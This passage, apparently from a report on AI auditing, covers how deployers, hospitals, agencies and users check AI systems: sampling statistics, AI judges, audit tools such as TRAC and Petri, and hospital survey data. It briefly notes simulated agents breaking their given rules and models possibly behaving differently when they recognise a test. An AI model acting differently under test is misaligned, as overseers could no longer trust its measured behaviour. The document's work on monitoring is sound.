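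Most of these companies tell customers exactly what they must not do with the model, but give them little against which to check the model's own behaviour. IBM was the only company with repeatable risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, whereas risk results could make lawsuits more likely.

The average company scored 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the questions changed between the two editions, so stricter questions may explain part of the fall. The scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and several companies have since replaced theirs.

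Buyers of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or booking travel with little supervision, have even less safety information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight items of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. For 25 agents they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and they could document third-party testing for only three. Four agents had a system card about the agent itself. The others had at most a card for the underlying model, which doesn't cover the tools, memory and instructions that turn a model into an agent.

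These counts don't distinguish a company that ran no tests from one that kept its results private. The gaps were largest for the products that deployers buy. Business platforms were missing 66% of the items, and chat assistants were missing 44%. HubSpot says that a security firm tried to break into Breeze, its agent builder, but it publishes neither the methods nor the results, so customers have no figures to compare with their own experience.

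### What a deployer can and can't see

A deployer sees a system's inputs and outputs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, call this black-box access, and users and outside researchers usually have no more than this. The provider's own staff can examine the model's internals and its training data. Regulators and trusted auditors have a level of access between these two.

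Deployers have one advantage over outside researchers, a record of real cases, but that record may be incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provide a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 either don't monitor usage or only notify the user when they reach a limit. An office that wants to know whether its agent asked for approval before each payment may find no log.

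Wan and colleagues scored 13 models, of which only five have available weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A deployer with the weights can run its own copy and be sure that the version doesn't change, though very few deployers could predict a model's behaviour by inspecting the weights. A model may also have seen the test questions in its training data. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a deployer can't tell how far a published score reflects memorised answers.

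Customers also can't see each other's failures. If the same chatbot has already given wrong refund advice at 50 other travel agencies, the next agency won't know unless somebody tells it. It can't count on hearing about updates either. All 13 companies keep a change log, but at least six have no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, and HubSpot's platform selects the underlying model automatically. A change log lists only the changes that the provider knows about and decides to report, so it would have given no advance warning of the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

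Contracts and the law restrict testing further. To find out whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, somebody has to make the request. The provider's usage policy may forbid that, and the provider could close the tester's account. Deliberately trying to obtain sexual content involving minors can be a crime, so outsiders can't simply test the rule against producing it, which is one of the clearest in OpenAI's specification.

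Some providers offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Wan and colleagues looked for seven disclosures about monitoring after release, including a statement of safe harbour policy, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI made none of them. Five of the 13 companies say they give outside researchers free credits. Eighteen of the 30 agents have a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, sometimes with a reward. These limits affect researchers and curious users most. A travel agency that reads its own chatbot's conversations rarely needs the provider's permission, though it must respect its customers' privacy.

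### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agency reads n of the chatbot's answers and finds no mistakes. If each answer independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The agency can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about

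p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table assumes that an employee paid $30 an hour needs two minutes to compare an answer with the refund policy, and that the chatbot gives 100 answers a day.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean answers needed | Cost of reading them | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | 3 days |
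| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 | 8 years |

Good systems often fail this test. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, a sample of 3,000 answers will contain at least one mistake about 26% of the time. With one mistake in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the agency would need about 4,700 answers to support the same claim.

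Catching a bad system takes far less work than confirming a good one. Suppose the limit is 1 mistake in 1,000 answers but the true rate is 1 in 100. In a sample of 300 answers, the agency would see two or more mistakes about 80% of the time, compared with about 4% for a chatbot exactly at the limit. So a $300 check will usually expose a system whose error rate is ten times the limit, while confirming a good one costs at least $3,000. No number of clean answers can confirm that a system never breaks an absolute ban. Small deployers should expect their checks to catch gross failures, but should be wary of treating a clean result as proof of safety.

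The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the agency cares about. Suppose the agency makes up 300 questions and asks each one ten times. Repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 545 independent ones (3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If none of the answers is wrong, the test then supports an upper bound of about 1 in 180 on the error rate. Customers may also ask things the agency never thought of.

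Pooling helps with rare failures. If 100 agencies each contribute 3,000 answers with no mistakes, together they can support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the mistake rate, which one agency would need eight years to reach alone. But the agencies must have used the same version of the chatbot with similar instructions and handled comparable questions, and they must agree on what counts as a mistake. They also have to report which agency each case came from, because the overall rate can hide a much higher rate at one agency. If the pool contained three mistakes, all from one agency, the overall rate would be 1 in 100,000, but that agency's rate would be 1 in 1,000.

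Model updates limit how much evidence a deployer can collect about each version. If the provider replaces the model every three months, an agency that gets 100 answers a day collects about 9,000 from each version, enough to test a limit no stricter than 1 in 3,000. A hospital that scores ten patients a day for sepsis collects only 900 scores in that time.

### Who judges the answers

Reading the answers is the main expense in the table, and a second AI model could do most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model acting as judge costs one cent per answer, catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers. If 3,000 answers contain three mistakes, the judge catches 2.4 of them on average and raises about 30 false alarms. The judge costs $30 and an employee can read the 32 or so flagged answers for about $32, so the check costs about $62 instead of $3,000.

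If the judge misses a fifth of the mistakes, a clean result is also weaker evidence. The bound becomes 3/(0.8 × n), so the agency needs 3,750 answers to test a limit of 1 in 1,000, which still costs less than $80. Finding out how many mistakes the judge misses is harder. The agency could mix 20 deliberately wrong answers in with the real ones and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 16, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Deliberate mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones.

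People disagree about such judgements too. Two members of Wan and colleagues' team independently decided whether each company met each transparency criterion, and they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions (11%). If two reviewers at the agency disagreed that often about what counts as misstating the policy, they could not tell whether the failure rate was above or below 1 in 1,000 until they agreed on a stricter definition.

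The refund policy provides a right answer to test against, but a hospital testing a sepsis model has to wait for doctors' diagnoses. An employer that uses a program to reject job applicants never finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. The employer can still compare how often the program rejects men and women, but it can't tell from its records how many good applicants it lost.

### Monitoring without settled methods

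Larger organisations also struggle with these problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor a system after deployment.

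According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties include detecting drift (gradual change in the model's performance), collecting reliable ground truth, and piecing together logs scattered across several systems. Cost, privacy and a shortage of experts make these tasks harder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* adds gaps in standards and data sharing. If people who attend workshops on monitoring are still asking for methods, a small deployer such as a travel agency, which presumably knows less about monitoring, is unlikely to have any.

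Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a statistical problem. The auditor turns each safety condition into a measurable constraint, estimates the risk that the system is violating it, updates the estimate as new cases arrive, and intervenes when the risk passes an agreed threshold. The audit therefore produces a probability, which suits the noisy and incomplete evidence that deployers have.

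A common mistake in repeated checks is ignoring how the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. Suppose the agency tests its chatbot every week with a method that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Over a year, a good chatbot would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of setting off at least one false alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues point to newer "anytime-valid" methods, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the auditor checks. However, these methods usually need more data to detect a real problem.

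However, statistics can't determine which constraint to check. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found COMPAS biased against Black defendants, and the program's developer answered that it was fair by another measure.

An invented example shows how both can be right. In group A, 50 of 100 people reoffend, and the program flags 40 of them along with 10 people who don't. In group B, 20 of 100 people reoffend, and the program flags 16 of them along with 4 people who don't. In both groups, 20% of the people flagged don't reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable in each. But among people who don't reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20% in group A and only 5% in group B. Even with perfect data, a deployer would still need to know which of these two measures its safety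 condition refers to.

The proposal comes from a position paper that reports no new measurements of how well such audits work. The proposal also requires numerical safety conditions, but Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that much AI safety work still relies on recognising unsafe behaviour when it appears.

### Tools that make checks cheaper

Software can already help with the first step of a check, finding out what the conditions are. Wan and colleagues gave an AI agent the public documents that their own team had searched for six companies. On average, for 8 of the 100 questions the agent missed information that the team had found, and for 13 it found additional information. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, which experts had to remove. Searching by hand had taken the team weeks. A small deployer could use an ordinary chatbot in the same way to find the conditions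 in a long usage policy, as long as somebody reads the passages it picks out.

Automated behaviour audits go further and test the model. Anthropic has released two programs for this, Petri and Bloom, which anyone can download for free. A Petri user describes some situations in plain language. One AI model plays the customer and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and another scores the conversations. A Bloom user describes a single behaviour, such as flattering the customer, and the program generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appeared. The user pays for the model calls, so 300 conversations at an assumed 50 cents each would cost $150.

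These programs are good at finding behaviour that nobody has noticed, but they can't measure how often it happens in practice. If a model flatters the customer in 20 of 100 scenarios designed to provoke flattery, the rate among the agency's real customers could be far lower. Unless the agency connects its own system to the audit, the audit also tests the model without the instructions and tools the agency has added. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

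An outside tester can also check whether a service runs the model it advertises. A provider or reseller might save money by serving a smaller or compressed version. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference copy, and compares how often each answer comes up. Suppose the reference copy gives a certain answer 30% of the time and the service gives it 20% of the time. The tester needs about 290 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With short prompts, collecting them might cost less than a dollar. If the rates are 30% and 29%, the tester needs about 33,000 answers from each.

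The tester needs a reference copy of the model, and for a closed model only the provider has one. The agency can instead save the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions and repeat the questions every month. This can show that something has changed since the last test, but not whether the original model was the advertised one. A harmless software update may also cause a false alarm. Checking the new answers for mistakes is more useful. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the agency will almost certainly see at least one mistake in the answers to 200 varied questions. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 63%.

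For agents, many safety conditions are about the order of events, for example "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed". Alamdari and colleagues have built a tool called TRAC that checks logs against such rules using only the system's inputs and outputs. Somebody writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A language model then reads each log entry and labels the relevant facts, here whether the customer has paid and whether the product has shipped. After every entry, a conventional program works out what the rule still requires:

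- If the entry shows neither payment nor shipment, the rule stays as it is.
- If it shows payment, the rule is satisfied.
- If it shows shipment without payment, the rule is violated, and the program reports the entries that prove it.

Rules need deadlines for this to work. "Every valid invoice must eventually be paid" can never be violated, however old the invoice, because the payment might still arrive. If the rule instead requires payment within 30 days, a valid invoice that is still unpaid after that violates it.

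Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from AI agents that delivered packages, cooked and did simple science experiments in simulated worlds. The agents had been given the rules but sometimes broke them. TRAC, with a small, inexpensive model as the labeller, found violations at least as accurately as the largest language models judging the logs alone. The large models didn't reliably improve when given correct labels for every step, so their difficulty was in tracking the sequence of events.

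A second experiment tested whether language models could tell if one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their answers were nearly random at longer distances. Leading models handled this simple rule well but lost accuracy in the same way on a more complicated one. A deployer should therefore be careful about giving a chatbot a long log and asking whether the agent followed the rules.

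The comparison makes TRAC look somewhat better than it is, because Alamdari and colleagues determined the right answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. That measures the harm done by labelling errors but can't detect badly written rules. The logs also came from simulations, and business records are messier. TRAC's verdicts are guaranteed only if every label is correct. A labeller that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 labels in a row right, although many errors wouldn't change the verdict. The code is public, so a small deployer would pay mainly for labelling and for someone who can translate its rules into logic.

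One version of TRAC predicts violations up to three steps ahead and intervenes, for example by asking the agent for another answer or reminding it of the rule. This reduced violations with little loss of performance. This version is more a safeguard than a check, and it requires control over the agent while it is running, which customers of a finished product may not have.

Attestation uses cryptography to detect hidden changes to a deployed system. A special chip in the provider's data centre computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and model, and signs it with a key that outsiders can verify. The customer compares this fingerprint with one that the provider or an auditor has published. Verifying a signature takes almost no effort, but the provider has to install suitable hardware and publish the fingerprints, so a customer can't introduce attestation alone. A matching fingerprint also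 proves only that the model hasn't changed. This helps establish safety only if an auditor has found that version safe, in which case the customer knows that the audit applies to the model it is using.

A simpler use of signatures is already in operation. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs the requests it sends to websites, so a website's owner can confirm where a request came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent among the 30 that does this, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Affected persons, such as the owner of a small online shop, need to know they are dealing with an agent before they can check whether its conduct meets any safety conditions.

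### What a small deployer can afford

The small company in the earlier cost-benefit example would have gained $500 from a test. The table shows what the travel agency could do with $500 at the assumed prices above.

| Condition | What the agency needs | Can it check for $500? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the system only for its stated purpose | A list of who used it and for what | Yes |
| An agent gets approval before it pays | A detailed action log and a precise rule | Yes, if the log exists |
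| Fewer than 1 answer in 100 is wrong | 300 answers and an employee to read them | Yes |
| Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | 3,750 answers and an AI judge | Yes, if it knows how many mistakes the judge misses |
| Fewer than 1 answer in 100,000 is wrong | 375,000 answers and an AI judge | No |
| The provider hasn't changed the model | Saved questions and answers | Only large changes |
| The provider's internal safeguards work | Access to the provider's systems | No |

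With an AI judge, checking for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000 would cost about $7,500, which a large company could easily pay. But the agency would need ten years of conversations, and no version of the chatbot will last that long. A provider that serves millions of people could collect enough conversations in a day.

A hospital group can check more than the agency because it has more patients, its own analysts and enough business to demand better logs from its suppliers. It still can't see the provider's internal safeguards. A person at home can check the least. If she asks a chatbot ten questions a day and sees no mistakes for a month, she can put the failure rate below about 1 in 100, provided she would have recognised a mistake. She often lacks the knowledge to recognise one in medical or legal advice.

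## What hospitals, companies and public agencies do in practice

American hospitals provide the best evidence on what deployers do. Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA) sends an information technology survey to the chief executives of US hospitals, and the person who knows most about the subject, usually the chief information officer, completes it. Since 2023 the survey has included questions about predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment.

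In the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and four colleagues analysed the 2023 answers, and Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes their main results. In 2023, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for patients of one race.

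The results for 2024 look much better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI that year. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated its accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after putting it into use.

### How much checking increased

Anyone who puts 61% next to 82% will conclude that accuracy testing rose by 21 percentage points in a year, but most of that rise comes from a change in what the analysts counted. The AHA asked the same question in both years: what share of the hospital's models had it evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system? Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The 82% includes every hospital that evaluated at least a few models, whereas the 61% is close to the share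 that evaluated all or most of them. Chang and colleagues give both measures:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
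| Performance after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

Thorough testing rose by about 8 points for accuracy and 13 for bias. A separate analysis of the same survey, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same increases. The share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed, so hospitals that used to test some of their models seem to have begun testing most of them.

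A third analysis of the 2024 answers, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), gives lower figures and also includes hospitals whose models aren't connected to their electronic health records. It found that 66% of the hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% for bias, and 53% after launch. About 47% did all three and 33% did none. A practice counted only if it covered most of a hospital's models, so a hospital that tested three of its ten models would be among the 33%.

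Very few hospitals say that they test nothing. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. If Chang and colleagues kept these answers in their totals, as their notes imply, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals answered "none" to each question. The "don't know" answers are still a bad sign, because they came from the person who knows most about the hospital's technology.

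### Why thorough testing became more common

New legal duties are one possible explanation, but their timing fits poorly. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* mentions a federal rule that requires suppliers of certified health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. The rule puts the duty on suppliers, who had until the end of 2024 to comply, and the survey closed before then, though some hospitals may have prepared early. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026), too late to have affected the survey.

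The increase was also very uneven, which a rule covering all hospitals would not explain well. An appendix from ASTP, the federal health technology office that published the brief by Chang and colleagues, breaks the figures down by hospital type. The share that evaluated accuracy rose from 69% to 80% among Epic's customers, but went from 53% to 52% among customers of all other suppliers. It rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals that belong to a larger group and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

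This pattern fits the idea that suppliers have made testing easier. Most hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their health records. If that company builds a testing tool into its software, testing becomes easier for all its customers at once. But Epic's customers are also more likely to belong to hospital groups, and the AHA didn't ask what software hospitals used for their tests, so we can't use the figures to separate the effect of Epic from that of group membership.

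Learning could produce the same pattern, because once one team of analysts has worked out how to test a model, it can repeat the test at every hospital in its group. The survey therefore contains fewer independent decisions than answers. If a group with 40 hospitals sets up a central testing team, 40 answers may change together. Among for-profit hospitals, 85% evaluated accuracy and 85% evaluated bias in 2023, and both figures were 83% in 2024. No other type of hospital reported equal rates for the two. The most likely reason for the equal rates is that a few large for-profit chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

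Some of the change might not be real, because the response rate fell from 58% to 51% and a somewhat different set of hospitals answered in 2024. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, location and group membership, but couldn't correct for differences they didn't measure.

Supplier tools and central teams seem to explain the increase better than new laws do. If so, we shouldn't expect hospitals outside the large groups to catch up by themselves.

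### Which hospitals check least

The table gives the 2024 figures from ASTP's appendix. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count those that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Evaluates accuracy | Evaluates bias | Evaluates after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
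| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Epic customer | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another supplier | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

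Size matters less than group membership. Large hospitals are 9 percentage points more likely than small ones to evaluate accuracy, while hospitals in a group are 35 points more likely than independent ones. A small hospital in a large group can use the group's analysts and data. The gaps can't be added together because many independent hospitals are also small and rural.

Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in groups to evaluate their predictive AI, but they are also less likely to use it. About 22% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI without having evaluated most of it for accuracy (37% × 59%), compared with about 21% of hospitals in groups (86% × 24%). These figures include hospitals that answered "don't know". More than two-thirds of US hospitals belong to groups, and so do most of the hospitals that run largely untested models. Help for small independent hospitals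 would therefore reach only about a third of the hospitals running such models, though that share could grow as more small independent hospitals adopt AI.

In the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins and those that developed their own models were more likely to test for accuracy and bias, according to Healthcare Dive. A hospital that can build a model can test one more easily because it already has the data and staff. The hospitals that rely most on suppliers' accuracy claims are the least able to check them. Yet a bought model probably needs a local test more than one built in-house, because the supplier may have trained it on very different patients.

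Hospitals that used models to predict how inpatients would fare were more likely to test locally than those that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and her colleagues suggested that hospitals might see these other uses as less risky. The cost-benefit rule predicts this difference, since a missed case of sepsis can cost a hospital far more than a badly timed reminder. But the hospital's view of the risk may differ from the patient's. A billing model that wrongly marks a patient as unlikely to pay could harm her while costing the hospital very little.

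Nong's team suggested that a hospital might skip a thorough evaluation because of the cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, an underestimate of the possible harm, or a belief that nobody requires it. These reasons were the team's suggestions, not survey answers. Most of them fit the cost-benefit rule, but a hospital that underestimates the harm may skip a check that would have been worth its cost.

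### What the survey can't show

All these figures depend on hospitals describing their own conduct accurately. Huang and colleagues warn that managers may misremember, interpret the questions differently or give answers that make their hospital look good. About 45% of hospitals didn't return the technology survey, and these were more often small, rural and independent. Weighting helps correct for those differences, but it can't correct for the possibility that hospitals that neglect their models are also less likely to answer surveys.

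The survey also doesn't define "evaluated". A hospital that once tried a model on 50 patients can give the same answer as one that reviews a year of cases every month. The monitoring question is hardly stricter. It covers any "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single test after launch would count.

To complete a check, a hospital must know the condition, observe the system, judge the result and act on it. The survey mostly covers observation. It doesn't cover what accuracy the supplier claimed, what the hospital measured, or whether the hospital changed anything afterwards. So the 71% of hospitals that evaluate most of their models for accuracy should be read as an upper limit on the share that completes these checks for most models, which could be much lower.

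It is also unclear who would act. In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Only 3% said that nobody was. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each review the same models. Several reviewers can catch errors that one would miss, but sharing the task can also create a volunteer's dilemma within a single organisation, in which a committee, a department head and an executive each assume that one of the others has checked.

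### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

A hospital can get much worse results from a model than its supplier reports, as happened with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays there. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

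*Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses the case as an example of a model that looks successful because its developer tested it on a different population. Results also depend on how researchers measure sepsis, and they can disagree about when it began and whether to count an alert that arrives after doctors have started treatment. But the 0.65 that Patel and colleagues found by pooling outside studies is close to the Michigan result.

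The Michigan test covered hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and its results came out in June 2021, more than a year and a half after the last stay. Many hospitals were already using the model by then, without a result that would have interested all of them. Much of that delay is normal for a medical study, but it would be too long for an AI system whose supplier updates it every few months.

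Epic later released a second version, and Wong, Currey and colleagues measured 0.82 for Michigan's fine-tuned copy. The two Michigan results may not be strictly comparable, and the order of events doesn't prove that outside tests caused the redesign. But the case fits the earlier prediction about large parties. A big university hospital had the records, the researchers and a reason to publish, and every other customer could read the result without paying for it.

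Michigan's result should also have given other hospitals a reason to test the model on their own patients. Two years later, more than a third of the hospitals with predictive models still hadn't evaluated most of those models for accuracy.

### Generative AI in hospitals

The most recent AHA survey shows that hospitals are adopting AI much faster than thorough testing spread between 2023 and 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative AI tools built into the electronic health record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use is software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which 73% of hospitals have.

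Hospitals with experience using predictive models won't necessarily test generative AI. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of generative AI in 2024 with how those hospitals tested their predictive models. They counted three practices: evaluating most or all predictive models for accuracy, evaluating them for bias, and evaluating them after launch.

| Practices the hospital followed | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
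|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Four out of five hospitals that followed all three practices already used generative AI or planned to within a year, but half of those had not yet started. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals were more cautious and wanted better evidence first. The hospitals that adopted it fastest did some testing but not all of it. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Everson and colleagues still found that, among hospitals that had adopted generative AI or planned to within a year, those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than those with only one.

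Testing software that drafts medical notes differs from testing a sepsis score because no single number shows whether a note is accurate. Somebody has to compare the note with what the patient and doctor said. The doctor was in the room, so she is better able to check each note than a chatbot user is to check an answer about an unfamiliar subject. But a tired doctor may sign the note without reading it closely.

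The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks how many generative AI tools a hospital has evaluated on its own data. It also asks for what share of its AI tools the hospital has information on testing and intended use, and for what share that information is available to the people who use them. These questions address whether hospitals and users know a tool's safety conditions, a step the earlier surveys left out. The paper by Richwine and colleagues covers only adoption.

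### Companies

The evidence on other private deployers is much weaker. The *2025 AI Governance Survey*, which the research firm Gradient Flow carried out with Pacific AI, reports the widely quoted figure that 48% of organisations monitor their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift or misuse. The survey's figure for small companies is only 9%.

Pacific AI sells AI governance products, so it benefits if companies believe that most of them neglect governance. Its survey also relies on people who chose to answer questions about AI governance, so it represents companies less reliably than a weighted survey of all hospitals represents hospitals. These people probably work at companies that pay more attention to governance than most, in which case even 48% is too high. The 9% could also be based on only a few answers.

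The direction of the gap is more believable than its size. A small company has less to lose, fewer cases to learn from and often nobody whose job includes testing software. Small hospitals have some of the same problems, but the gap between them and large hospitals is far narrower than 9% versus 48%. One reason may be that many small hospitals belong to a group that does the checking for them, while a travel agency or a local shop usually doesn't. Small hospitals also work in a heavily regulated industry where mistakes can kill people. Small companies are therefore probably much less likely to check than small hospitals, though 9% is only a rough estimate.

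### Public agencies

A public agency has to know which AI systems it uses before it can check them. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined lists of AI uses from 20 agencies. The lists contained about 1,200 current and planned uses, and 15 of the agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. An agency with an incomplete list may still test the systems it considers important, but nobody can confirm from the list that it has tested all its systems.

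Cities have had similar trouble with ShotSpotter, which uses microphones, software and human reviewers to alert police to gunfire. More than 150 cities have bought it. Its maker, SoundThinking, advertises an accuracy of 97%, a figure that depends on police departments reporting the system's mistakes. If officers find nothing at an address and don't report an error, the alert counts as correct, so unreported false alarms raise the advertised accuracy.

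Auditors in some cities have compared the alerts with what police found. Chicago's inspector general reviewed about 50,000 alerts from 2020 and early 2021, and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9% of them. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed shootings in 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. These figures don't show that the other alerts were false, because somebody can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. The true accuracy could lie anywhere between the auditors' figures and the company's. But the audits show that a city can check a supplier's claim against its own records at modest cost, and that the police departments using the system had not established its accuracy themselves.

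Size, data and expertise make it feasible for a deployer to check a system, but the deployer also needs to expect that a failure will hurt it. New York's police department, which had used ShotSpotter since 2015, had all the usual predictors of checking except that expectation. It is the largest police department in the country, had plenty of data and could have hired any expert it needed. When an alert is false, the department loses some officers' time, but much of the remaining harm falls on the people those officers stop and question. By contrast, a hospital that misses sepsis has a dying patient on its own ward and perhaps a lawsuit.

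## What individual users and affected people notice and report

The police department lacked a motive to check ShotSpotter, but the people its officers stop after a false alert have one. Many users of other systems have a motive too, and there are so many users that somebody may find a fault even if hardly anyone looks for it. Users also do things with a system that its provider never thought to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) mentions a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning program, but learned only after launch that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

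### From noticing to public pressure

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for ordinary users detecting and investigating harmful behaviour in a system they are already using. Most of these efforts are informal checks, and they rarely start from a stated safety condition. Users compare what they see with their own idea of what is acceptable, so they can find a fault without reading the provider's documents.

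An everyday audit can go through four phases, though many stop early. Someone comes across a fault, tells other people, and works with them to propose and test explanations. If enough pressure builds, the provider or an authority acts.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video service Zoom had trouble with a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures, and its preview showed only Madland, who is white. When he swapped the two faces and posted the picture again, the preview still showed only him.

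Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell at either end. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, a user swapped the ties and got the same result. People also tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained in the discussion that the software didn't use facial recognition.

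Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Users took only a few days to make the fault public. Twitter apologised within days and explained the software in a blog post on 1 October, but it did not remove the automatic cropping until May 2021, about eight months after the fault became public.

The users' tests correctly showed the direction of the bias but were less reliable for judging its size. When Kyra Yee and two colleagues at Twitter measured it on many pairs of faces in 2021, they found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, far less than the McConnell pictures alone would have suggested. Measuring a bias this small takes hundreds or thousands of pictures.

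A fault can also go uncorrected after somebody notices it. In January 2019, 20 months before Madland's post, a user pointed out that the same software had cut off the heads of two women in a picture but not those of two men. Very few people joined in, and Twitter changed nothing. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the different responses to the two posts, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but don't settle on one.

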